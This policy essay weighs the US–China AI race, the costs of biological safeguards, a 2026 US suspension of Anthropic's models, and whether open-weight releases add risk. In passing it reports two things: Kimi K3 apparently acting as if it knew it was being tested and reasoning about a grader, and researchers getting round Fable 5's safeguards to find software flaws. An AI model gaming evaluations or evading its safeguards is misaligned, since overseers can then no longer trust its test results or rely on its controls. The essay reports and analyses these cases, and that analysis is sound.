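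Supporters of the race reply that a superintelligence, unlike electricity, could design its own replacement. It might invent a weapon and also plan the factory that makes it, so its owner would not have to wait for a generation of engineers. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept a version of this distinction. They use related work by Ding and Allan Dafoe to argue that if AI improves gradually, other countries can keep up without being at the forefront, and the leader never gets far enough ahead to dominate them. This argument would not apply if AI improved in a sudden jump.

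### Is China racing?

How likely China is to overtake America depends partly on whether its government is trying to build superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, thinks the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, agree that it is far from obvious that there is a race. They do not see the secrecy and controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and China does not publicly act as though it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They also doubt that America has raced consistently, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under some conditions. However, they cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

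Aschenbrenner expected China to start racing once its leaders understood what AI could do, though he did not claim that it was already racing in 2024. He compared it to Google, which seemed far behind when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 and was competing seriously a year and a half later. His prediction is a sensible reason to prepare, but it is hard to test, because a Chinese programme would confirm it and without one he could still say that China had not started yet.

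Rendall and colleagues point out that much of the lobbying about China comes from the technology industry, and that groups with inside information and something to gain have exaggerated foreign threats before. The "missile gap" is a famous case. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to America. Many Americans then came to believe the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The Air Force, which wanted money for missiles and bombers, gave some of the highest estimates, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960.

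| | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| **US intelligence estimate of August 1958, for 1960** | Up to 100 |
| **The same estimate, for 1961 or 1962** | Up to 500 |
| **US intelligence estimate of September 1961** | 10 to 25 launchers |
| **Probable actual number in 1961** | About 4 |

The 1958 estimate described what Soviet industry could build, but many people treated it as a forecast of what the Soviets would build. The United States was ahead, and had expanded its missile force partly because of a gap that did not exist. Some historians think Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to offset the American advantage. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war in that crisis at between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025).

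The fact that the missile gap was exaggerated does not prove that a rival's progress in AI is exaggerated too. American intelligence had earlier underestimated the Soviet atomic program, judging that the first bomb would most probably be ready by mid-1953, when the first test took place in August 1949. AI estimates may also stay uncertain for longer than missile estimates did. Satellites eventually let analysts count missiles, but Sullivan points out that nobody can count algorithms in the same way. The missile gap is still a reason to distinguish what a rival could build from what it is building, and to ask who produced the estimate.

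### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that America should not race to build superintelligence, even if supporters of a race are right about it. They grant that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. They show how the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous. They call this the Manhattan Trap, after the Manhattan Project.

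War is the earliest danger. If China's leaders expected an American superintelligence to make their nuclear weapons useless, they would see the project as a threat to their survival. They might attack American data centres or chip factories with hacking or conventional missiles, hoping the war would stay limited. The United States could escape this danger if China did not understand what was at stake, but then China would not be racing and America would have less reason to hurry. America could try to keep the project secret, but its energy use, buildings and staff would be hard to hide. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that America would have no spare time for safety. Better security would stop Chinese spies from stealing the research, which would otherwise leave America with little to gain from racing, but it would also give China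 more reason to attack.

Even if America avoided war, it could lose control of the AI it built. Katzke and Futerman argue that a machine able to defeat every army would be the worst possible thing to lose control of. They also argue that a decisive advantage would require a sudden jump in ability, which would leave little time to work out how to control the machine. A race would shorten that time further. They do not estimate how likely a loss of control is.

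Winning the AI race would also be dangerous, because the few people in control of the AI could overpower the rest of the American government as easily as a foreign one. Courts and Congress would depend on those people's goodwill, so the United States might lose its democracy even though it had raced to protect it.

Rendall and colleagues share much of this view but are less convinced about war. They suspect that politicians will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power to stop what looks like harmless computing. They think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were clearly starting to improve itself, and that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman's argument about war and the case for racing both assume that governments understand the stakes, so both become weaker if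 politicians are that complacent.

### Can two rivals hold back?

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, in which both countries would prefer that nobody raced and each would race only if it expected the other to. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, the usual description of an arms race, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with invented payoffs, shown here for one country.

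| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| **This country holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **This country races** | 2 | 1 |

If this country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p) = p + 1. Holding back is better when p is greater than 1/9, so the country needs to be only about 11% confident that its rival will hold back. The threshold is this low because of the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the threshold would be 50%. If racing alone were worth more than 10, the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries would race.

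Aschenbrenner in effect believes the payoff for racing while the other side holds back is very high. He calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because each government would be tempted to break it and would fear the other was about to. Katzke and Futerman would say he has left out the chance that the winner starts a war or loses control of its AI. Neither side has measured these payoffs, so calling the situation one kind of dilemma or the other does little to resolve the disagreement.

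An agreement would also need inspection. The short version of the Manhattan Trap in AI Frontiers argues that a superintelligence project would need huge, easily recognised facilities, and that even imperfect inspection could be enough because both countries badly want to avoid a race. Sullivan's experience suggests that such an agreement would be difficult. His government negotiated for more than a year to get a joint statement with China that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would be further complicated because the same model can serve both science and war. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which inspectors could hardly monitor.

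The Manhattan Trap argues against a race to superintelligence. It does not show that America should stop trying to keep a general advantage in technology, which Katzke and Futerman say is a different policy. But it does create a problem for the claim that losing the lead would be catastrophic. A rival's short lead is unlikely to become permanent power if AI improves gradually. It could matter enormously if AI jumps suddenly, but that is also when racing is most dangerous. America could still try to keep its lead without racing, for example by withholding chips to slow China, as Amodei proposes.

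### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Aschenbrenner has a good reply to people who say that racing makes AI less safe. He agrees that a close race would be terrible for safety, and concludes that America should be far ahead. A country with a two-year lead, unlike one with a two-month lead, could stop for six months at a critical moment to check that it could control its AI. He also wants America to use its strong position to impose safety rules on everyone else, as it once offered help with civilian nuclear power in return for promises not to build bombs.

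In this version of the argument, the lead is valuable because America can use part of it to be cautious. An advocate who refuses to use even a month of it to test a dangerous model therefore can't rely on this argument.

Rendall and colleagues think the plan requires too much to go right. China would have to refrain from attacking while America built superintelligence, and then either accept American rules or lose a war that did an acceptable amount of damage. The American government would also have to want the safety rules, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration worries about whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intended. They list three risks of a race: America could lose it, it could lead to war, or humans could lose control of AI. At most one country can win, so an American decision to race might provoke the Chinese effort that Aschenbrenner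 fears.

They would rather start with safety research that helps both countries. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Safer Soviet weapons benefited America too, and neither country would gain if its rival lost control of a superintelligence. Sharing research would work even without a treaty, because each government could publish what it learned. But methods for controlling AI may also make it more useful, so sharing them could help a rival catch up. Shared research would also not stop a government from using a perfectly obedient AI to oppress people.

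### Has anyone estimated the probability?

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the probability that a lost American lead would end in catastrophe. Aschenbrenner says whoever leads in superintelligence will probably gain a decisive advantage, but he gives no figure for the whole sequence from lost lead to catastrophe. Katzke and Futerman use two made-up probabilities to show how a government might reason. In their example, America believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if America does not. If the American government considered those two outcomes equally bad, it would build one. Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could change that choice by making a Chinese project less likely.

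The nearest published estimate is probably Caplan's. In 2008 he guessed that there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. This covers every route to such a government, with or without China or AI. He put the chance at only 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25% if it fell to one. On those figures, the danger depends much more on whether independent countries survive than on which of them has the best AI.

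## How much of the lead do biological safeguards cost?

The lost-lead argument assumes that caution slows the United States enough to matter. Mark Zuckerberg thinks even a month could matter, and a month is a quarter of a four-month lead. But many biological safeguards take much less than a month, and delaying the release of one model need not delay the next. A safeguard reduces the lead in capability only if it takes computing power, researchers or money away from developing more capable models. Otherwise the losses are in users, income or useful research.

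These losses fall on different people, and only some safeguards still work after a developer publishes a model's weights.

| Safeguard | Who bears most of the cost | Does it work on a published model? |
|---|---|---|
| **Screening DNA orders** | DNA suppliers and their customers | Yes, whichever model the attacker used |
| **Testing before release** | The developer, in staff and time | Only by informing the decision to publish |
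| **Filtering training data** | Biologists who need the missing knowledge | Yes, until someone restores the knowledge |
| **Blocking requests with classifiers** | Biologists whose requests the system refuses | No, because users can run the model without them |
| **Withholding weights** | People who want to adapt a model or run it privately | Not applicable |
| **Suspending a model** | Every customer | No, because downloaded copies keep working |

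### Screening, testing and filtering

A company that makes synthetic DNA can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who is buying. Suppliers pay for the software and for staff to review suspicious orders, and some honest biologists wait longer for their DNA, but the screening doesn't delay AI companies' training. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel want more rigorous screening because even the best safeguards inside a model will leave some potential for misuse.

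Screening has gaps. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software missed many of them. After updates, the software caught about 97% of the redesigned versions most likely to work. Screening also can't stop an order to a supplier that doesn't use it. Still, if Greenblatt is right that much better screening could eliminate most of the risk from amateurs, it offers a lot of protection and requires giving up almost none of the AI lead.

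Testing before release takes more of a developer's time. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss for extra safety tests. Özcan and colleagues describe how the company trained the model to perform malicious tasks, to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models and released it on 5 August, so the July delay lasted five weeks at most. Two days later the company released GPT-5, a much stronger closed model, so the delay evidently did not stop its most advanced work.

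A test protects people only if the developer acts on a bad result. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its guardrails have since appeared, so the protection depends on whether OpenAI correctly judged what such versions could do. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations. This fits the premise that caution slows American developers more than Chinese ones, though the delay was a matter of weeks and affected one open model.

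Developers can also remove dangerous biology from the text a model learns from. The best-known test of this is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, including researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. They trained language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. The filter used a list of technical terms to flag suspect documents, then a small AI model to remove the dangerous ones.

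Filtering text about biological threats out of the training data used less than 1% of the computing power that training required. On the same chips, 1% more computing would add one day to a 100-day training run, which is less than 1% of a four-month lead. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and they showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

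The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and a much larger model might infer some of what the filter removed. Filtered models could also use dangerous information that a user gave them or that they found with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues were not testing a product they sold, but EleutherAI publishes open models and has an interest in finding ways to do so safely.

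### Classifiers and the biologists they refuse

A classifier is a small AI system that monitors a conversation and intervenes when a request or an answer looks dangerous. It requires extra computing power every time someone uses the main model. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that its first version increased the computing needed to run a model by about 24%. A successor in January 2026 reduced that to about 1% and refused about one in 2,000 requests in ordinary use. Testers spent 1,700 hours attacking the successor and found one serious weakness. All of these figures come from Anthropic.

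The earlier classifiers seem to have imposed very little burden, but Anthropic restricted its next major model, Claude Fable 5, much more drastically. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic's tests found the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic therefore launched it in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. When the classifier detected one, a weaker model answered instead.

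Outside testers confirmed that the block was broad. Vals AI, a company that tests models, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. When Artificial Analysis, another testing company, ran its general index, the weaker model took over on about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions. The safeguard therefore made the model almost useless for biology but barely affected work such as accounting.

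On 7 August Anthropic introduced a narrower classifier, which reduced these handovers in biology by about 85% in the company's own tests. Patients could now ask about laboratory results, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. But requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

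By September, Anthropic was telling customers that its biology classifiers were among those with the lowest false positive rates. The classifiers can still refuse legitimate scientists, because Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the request is outside the classifier's intended scope, and that scope includes research with both good and bad uses. A virologist developing a vaccine may therefore receive a refusal that Anthropic counts as correct. Anthropic may also charge her for the refused request, since it bills for some blocked biology requests to discourage attackers.

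Neither the company nor the testers counted the experiments that these refusals delayed or the scientists who went elsewhere. Anthropic has since started a programme that gives verified life scientists more permissive safeguards. If verification is quick, much of this disruption could disappear, though it might remain considerable for a small laboratory without a well-known institution behind it.

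Anthropic argues that blocking biology with a broad classifier let it release Fable 5 to everyone else sooner. The alternative was to hold the model back for "weeks or months" while it improved the safeguards. Blocking biology looks worse against an immediate release without biological safeguards, but Anthropic thought such a release could be catastrophic.

A less visible drawback of the safeguards is reduced privacy, because Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to detect attacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this "carries real costs for us with customers" but does not estimate them. A hospital or law firm might reject the model for this reason even if the classifier never blocked its requests.

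### Withholding the weights

Withholding a model's weights keeps all these controls in place, provided nobody steals the weights. Unlike a classifier, it also stops people from running the model on their own machines or adapting it deeply. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic value of open-weight models. They cite an estimate that open-source software will eventually contribute about 2.2% to national output, but the estimate covers all open-source software, and most of that value would remain if a few companies kept their best AI models closed.

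In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) makes the adoption argument for publishing model weights. He thinks America cannot outcompete Chinese open models with closed models alone, partly because open models are often cheaper.

Closed models are often better business for the developer, though. Hedlin notes that some companies that publish their weights struggle to raise money, because investors see less profit in a free product. He wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American companies that build safe and capable open models. If he is right about fundraising, withholding weights may reduce America's lead in adoption, because fewer people abroad would use its models, but protect its lead in capability by helping its companies pay for the next model.

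### The suspension of June 2026

Suspension is the most disruptive safeguard, and the United States tried it in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending software.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* (Dasgupta, 2026) explains that the department did this by placing the models under the Export Administration Regulations. Citing Bloomberg, Zhao Ying reported in *当Fable 5全球下架，GLM 5.2逼近Opus 4.8“意义重大”* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saw an unacceptable risk of foreign military intelligence agencies exploiting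 the models.

Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. The Associated Press called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict advanced AI (*Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

The government's concern was hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify flaws in software. In one case the model also wrote code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but if it is correct, the suspension removed very little hacking ability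 from the world.

Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the order. Zhao reports that it scored 74.4 on FrontierSWE, a test of long programming tasks, against 75.1 for Opus 4.8. On the harder SWE-Marathon, it scored 13.0 against 26.0 for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 stayed on sale throughout, so customers who lost Fable 5 could still buy an American model instead of a Chinese one.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also interrupted more harmless programming work, so some of the disruption continued after the suspension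 ended.

The stated concern was cybersecurity, so the case is evidence about the losses from an abrupt suspension, not those from biological safeguards. Fable 5's biology classifier had been running since launch and was not part of the dispute. A suspension at a few hours' notice also differs greatly from a test that customers know about in advance.

### Did customers leave for good?

On 2 July, Chen and Soni (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Z.ai narrows gap with OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that GLM-5.2 ranked above Anthropic's models on OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers switch between many companies' models. Some experts told them that the suspension and the delayed public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had increased demand for GLM-5.2. The R Street Institute reached a similar conclusion. But GLM-5.2 was also new, capable and cheap, so it would probably have gained users anyway.

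Chinese models were already leading American ones on OpenRouter before the suspension, though the suspension may have widened the gap. In the week of 7 to 13 September, OpenRouter's users sent 61.2 trillion tokens through Chinese models and 21.8 trillion through American ones, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). That was the 20th week in a row that Chinese models had led, so the streak began in late April, more than six weeks before the suspension.

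OpenRouter is also a poor sample of the market. Its customers chose a service that makes switching between models easy, while many large companies buy directly from Anthropic or through a cloud provider. Token counts measure the amount of text, so a cheap model running all night can outweigh an expensive one that answers a few important questions.

Anthropic's accounts show no obvious collapse. In the second quarter of 2026, which included the whole suspension, its revenue was $11.56 billion, more than twice that of the first quarter, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, an article on the company's filing to go public. By 30 September, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier.

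Growth did slow after the suspension, with revenue rising by 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to customers' dislike of several Anthropic models, strong competition from OpenAI and the data retention that came with Fable 5. He does not mention the suspension as a cause. If he is right, data retention, a safeguard Anthropic chose, may have lost it more business than the government's order did, although nobody has separated the two effects.

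After the order, the forecasting company FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public by 21 May 2027 from about 88% to about 78%. It was less worried about lost customers than about Anthropic having to explain to regulators and investors that the government could switch off the company's best product. A delay in going public can mean less money for computing power, which is one way a short suspension could affect capability later.

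The ban on foreign employees could have affected capability more directly, since for two weeks or more some of Anthropic's researchers could not use its best model. Neither the company nor the government has published an estimate of the lost work. Anthropic could still train other models. There is no public evidence that the 18 days moved China closer to overtaking America in capability.

### Anthropic's changed promise

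Competition can also change a safety policy before anyone measures how much the policy slows development. Since 2023 Anthropic had promised to pause development if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It dropped that unconditional promise in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

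Anthropic's reasoning is the lost-lead argument applied to a company. If one developer stops and the others continue, the careful one may lose its influence without making anyone safer. But the competitor could be OpenAI, so Anthropic's policy might prevent a pause even if every Chinese developer were far behind. It also makes a pause least likely when the race is closest, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

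The change is evidence that Anthropic thinks a full pause would sacrifice much of the lead. It is weaker evidence about safeguards that would sacrifice less, since four months later Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions on its best public model. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic has now told investors that strict Western rules could let competitors in less regulated countries grow faster. Companies list every risk they can think of in documents for investors, partly to avoid lawsuits, so the warning does not show that competitors have grown faster for this reason.

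### Can publishing a model give the lead away?

An open release may reduce America's lead in capability more than any of these safeguards would, because Chinese companies can download the model too. A month of testing before release would make American customers wait, but it would also delay Chinese access.

A rival with the weights can run the model and also train it further for its own purposes, including military ones, which saves much of the expense of starting from nothing. In January 2025 DeepSeek published several smaller models that it had made by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on the outputs of its own R1. A rival can also distil a downloaded model into a different one. A company can try to detect distillation of a closed model and cut off the customer, but it cannot monitor a downloaded model running on someone else's computers.

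Published methods help rivals too. Zhao reports that GLM-5.2 uses a technique called IndexShare, which cuts the computing needed for very long documents to about a third. American engineers can borrow the idea from the published model, just as Chinese engineers can learn from American releases. The country that is ahead usually has more to lose from this exchange.

A country that downloads another country's published model weights does not get the training data, the code, or the chips needed to run the model for millions of people or to train its successor. Publication can therefore give both countries the same model to use, but much of the gap in what they can build may remain.

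Hedlin suggests that the leading closed developers sell American open-weight companies the right to distil their models. This would produce better American open models and might win users from Chinese ones. But if the American buyer then published its weights, Chinese developers could download them and get much of what the buyer had paid for. An American open model would attract few users unless it was better than the Chinese ones, and then Chinese developers would have the most to gain from copying it.

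## What does American restraint achieve if Chinese models stay open?

The replacement objection is that an American company removes very little danger by withholding a model's weights if a Chinese company has already published an equally dangerous model. A novice trying to make a biological weapon could get just as much help from the Chinese one.

The objection depends on three conditions. The Chinese model must be as good at the dangerous parts of biology, which a high score in programming does not establish. Its refusals must be easy to remove. Would-be attackers must also be able to run it, which is harder than downloading it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China (2026), and *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that running the most capable models at full capacity can require hardware worth millions of dollars. An attacker could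 rent access from a hosting company, but the company could watch for suspicious requests. An American model that was no better at biology than the Chinese one but ran on a laptop could therefore help more people do harm.

When the conditions do hold, they also weaken the case for release. A programmer, hospital or university that can already download Kimi K3 gains little from an American model of the same ability. Someone who says that another American model adds nothing for terrorists, because they already have an equivalent, cannot also say that it would greatly speed up medical research. The remaining benefits come from the model being American. For example, it might win customers who distrust Chinese software, which would help adoption but give nobody a new capability.

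| Best open Chinese model, compared with the American one | Added biological risk from publishing the American model | Added capability for honest users | Added American adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clearly weaker** | Possibly large | Possibly large | Possibly large |
| **About equal** | Small | Small | Some |
| **Clearly stronger** | Almost none | Almost none | Little |

The best closed American models are still months ahead of the open Chinese ones, so most of them belong in the first row. The replacement objection is much stronger for a weaker American model that a company is considering publishing.

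### How OpenAI decided that gpt-oss added little

OpenAI faced that decision with gpt-oss in the summer of 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's tests with a deliberately misused version. OpenAI imagined an attacker who had machine-learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch.

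They first retrained gpt-oss so that it refused almost no unsafe requests, without making it less capable. Then they trained it further on biology and web searching. They tested the altered model on practical laboratory knowledge, errors in written procedures, failed experiments and attack planning. For comparison, they also tested OpenAI's closed o3 model and three open Chinese models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

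The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on practical knowledge and lower on the other three tests. It was about level with Kimi K2 on practical knowledge, slightly better than DeepSeek's model at finding errors in procedures, and clearly better than the Chinese models at troubleshooting. It did worse than human experts at finding errors. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability already available, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

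The comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added. OpenAI gave its own model special training but tested the Chinese models as they were, so an attacker could presumably have got more out of the Chinese models than their scores suggest. But OpenAI also wanted to publish gpt-oss, which may have biased its judgment in the other direction.

A small increase is also less reassuring if the existing models are already dangerous. In separate tests by SecureBio, the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. o3 had already reached the level at which the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the annual risk of a major epidemic at 1.5%. OpenAI may have been right that gpt-oss added little to existing open models, but those models were already not far below that level.

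Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can also add up. If each of ten successive releases scores four points higher on a biology test than the best open model before it, open models gain 40 points, even though every developer truthfully reports a small increase. Testers can catch this by also comparing each new model with a fixed reference, such as the best open model on a particular date. Developers could also agree not to publish models above a certain score, but if only one company stopped there, a competitor might soon pass it.

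### How good are the Chinese models at biology?

Much of the published evidence concerns Z.AI's GLM-5.2. The non-profit SaferAI judged it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks, which could serve either medicine or an attack.

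The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested the model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a confident wrong answer would count as compliance. The result is therefore evidence about GLM-5.2's removable safeguards but little evidence about its uplift.

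CAISI's capability tests included two sets of general science questions that cover biology. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on one and 74.5% on the other, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9% and 79.5%. The margins of error overlap on both. Overall, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about equal to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. These results suggest open models are close to closed ones in textbook science, but they don't show how much open models would help a novice with laboratory work.

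Evidence on the newer Kimi K3 is thinner. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. The biology software company LatchBio tested whether K3 would refuse a set of dangerous biological requests. Its report, *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, says that the model often behaved as if it knew it was in a test, and in one case reasoned about what a grader would check when there was no grader. K3's refusals in such a test are therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a real user.

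None of these tests shows that an open Chinese model matches Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic found could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. For now, the evidence for the replacement objection is stronger in programming than in dangerous biology.

### What is a delay of a few months worth?

If open Chinese models match a closed American model six months later, withholding the American weights delays open access to its capabilities by about six months. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats a similar lag in open models' hacking abilities as a chance for defenders with access to closed models to act before the same abilities become available without safeguards.

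Suppose a capable open model adds a 0.1% chance of a pandemic in each of the next ten years. Suppose also that better screening of DNA orders would remove 90% of that added risk but take six months to set up. These numbers are invented.

| | Open model available now | Open model available in six months |
|---|---|---|
| **No better screening** | 1.0% | 0.95% |
| **Better screening after six months** | 0.145% | 0.095% |

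The delay lowers the ten-year risk by 0.05 percentage points in both rows. That is a twentieth of the total risk without screening but about a third with it, because with screening the delay removes the only months when the model would be public and the defence missing. Screening lowers the risk far more, by about 0.86 percentage points.

A delay deserves more of the credit if the defence would not exist without it. For instance, officials might learn from a closed model that the danger is real, and require screening before anyone publishes an equivalent. If they would otherwise have done nothing, the delay led to the reduction from 1.0% to 0.095%. But if they do nothing during the delay either, it only postpones the danger.

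Only some defences can be ready in six months. DNA suppliers can update their screening software in that time, but building a vaccine factory takes years.

### Would China become more careful too?

If an American and a Chinese company both publish equally dangerous models, each can excuse itself with the replacement objection and truthfully say that withholding its own model would have changed little. But if both withheld their models, a would-be attacker would have neither. So the value of American restraint depends heavily on whether it makes Chinese restraint more likely.

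*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this kind of competition mathematically. Several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The model also includes enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, while at 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

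With two teams that know each other's capability, the leader's best choice is:

safety = lead in capability ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

If the leader chose more safety than this, the other team would gain by reducing its own safety and overtaking it. Suppose enmity is 0.5. A lead of 0.4 allows the leader a safety level of 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20%. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Halving enmity to 0.25 would then lower that chance to 60%.

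This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a large lead leaves room for caution. But the disaster in the model comes from the winner's own unsafe AI, so the formula doesn't apply directly to a terrorist who downloads someone else's AI.

The result changes if the leader can commit to a safety level first. Suppose its lead is 0.1, enmity is 0.5, and it publicly binds itself to a safety level of 0.5. The follower can now win with any safety level below 0.4, so it cuts fewer corners than the leader would have, and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to just over 60%. The leader loses the race, but it values a rival's safe victory at half its own, so on average it does almost as well as before. A government that considered a Chinese victory as bad as a disaster would never accept this, so the case for restraint depends heavily on how bad losing would be.

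Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe concluded in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that a closer race can be either more or less dangerous, partly because a state that is far behind may see a reckless gamble as its only chance. Keeping China far behind might therefore make American developers more careful and Chinese developers less so.

### The American renunciation of 1969

The United States has tried restraint with biological weapons themselves. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced them, ordered the destruction of American stocks and limited research to defence. In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the weapons but did not provide for routine inspections.

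The Soviet government then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the official account did not change until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme.

Even with a signed promise in return, American restraint clearly did not stop a rival that could hide what it was doing. But the Soviet programme was decades old by 1969, so the case does not show that restraint caused the expansion. It also doesn't show that restraint left the United States worse off. Giving up the American programme made sense even if Moscow cheated. American nuclear weapons already deterred a Soviet attack, and the biologist Matthew Meselson argued that the programme was pioneering a cheap weapon that poorer enemies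 could copy.

The same reasoning applies fairly well to a published model's detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, which adds little to American power but could add a lot to the power of a small group. But it applies badly to AI in general, which is useful for almost everything.

Open release also differs from the Soviet programme because it cannot be hidden: anyone can download the model. Each government could therefore easily check whether the other's companies were keeping a promise to withhold dangerous weights, though checking for secret military models would be as hard as ever.

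### What China has decided so far

Beijing may limit open models for its own reasons. Webster thinks the Chinese government wants both openness and control and has not yet decided how to balance them. Xi Jinping called for openness at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, and many people took this as an endorsement of open weights whatever the risk. Webster disagrees with that reading. Xi also said that countries should be more aware of risk and keep AI secure and controllable, and he ended by calling for better protection against loss of control.

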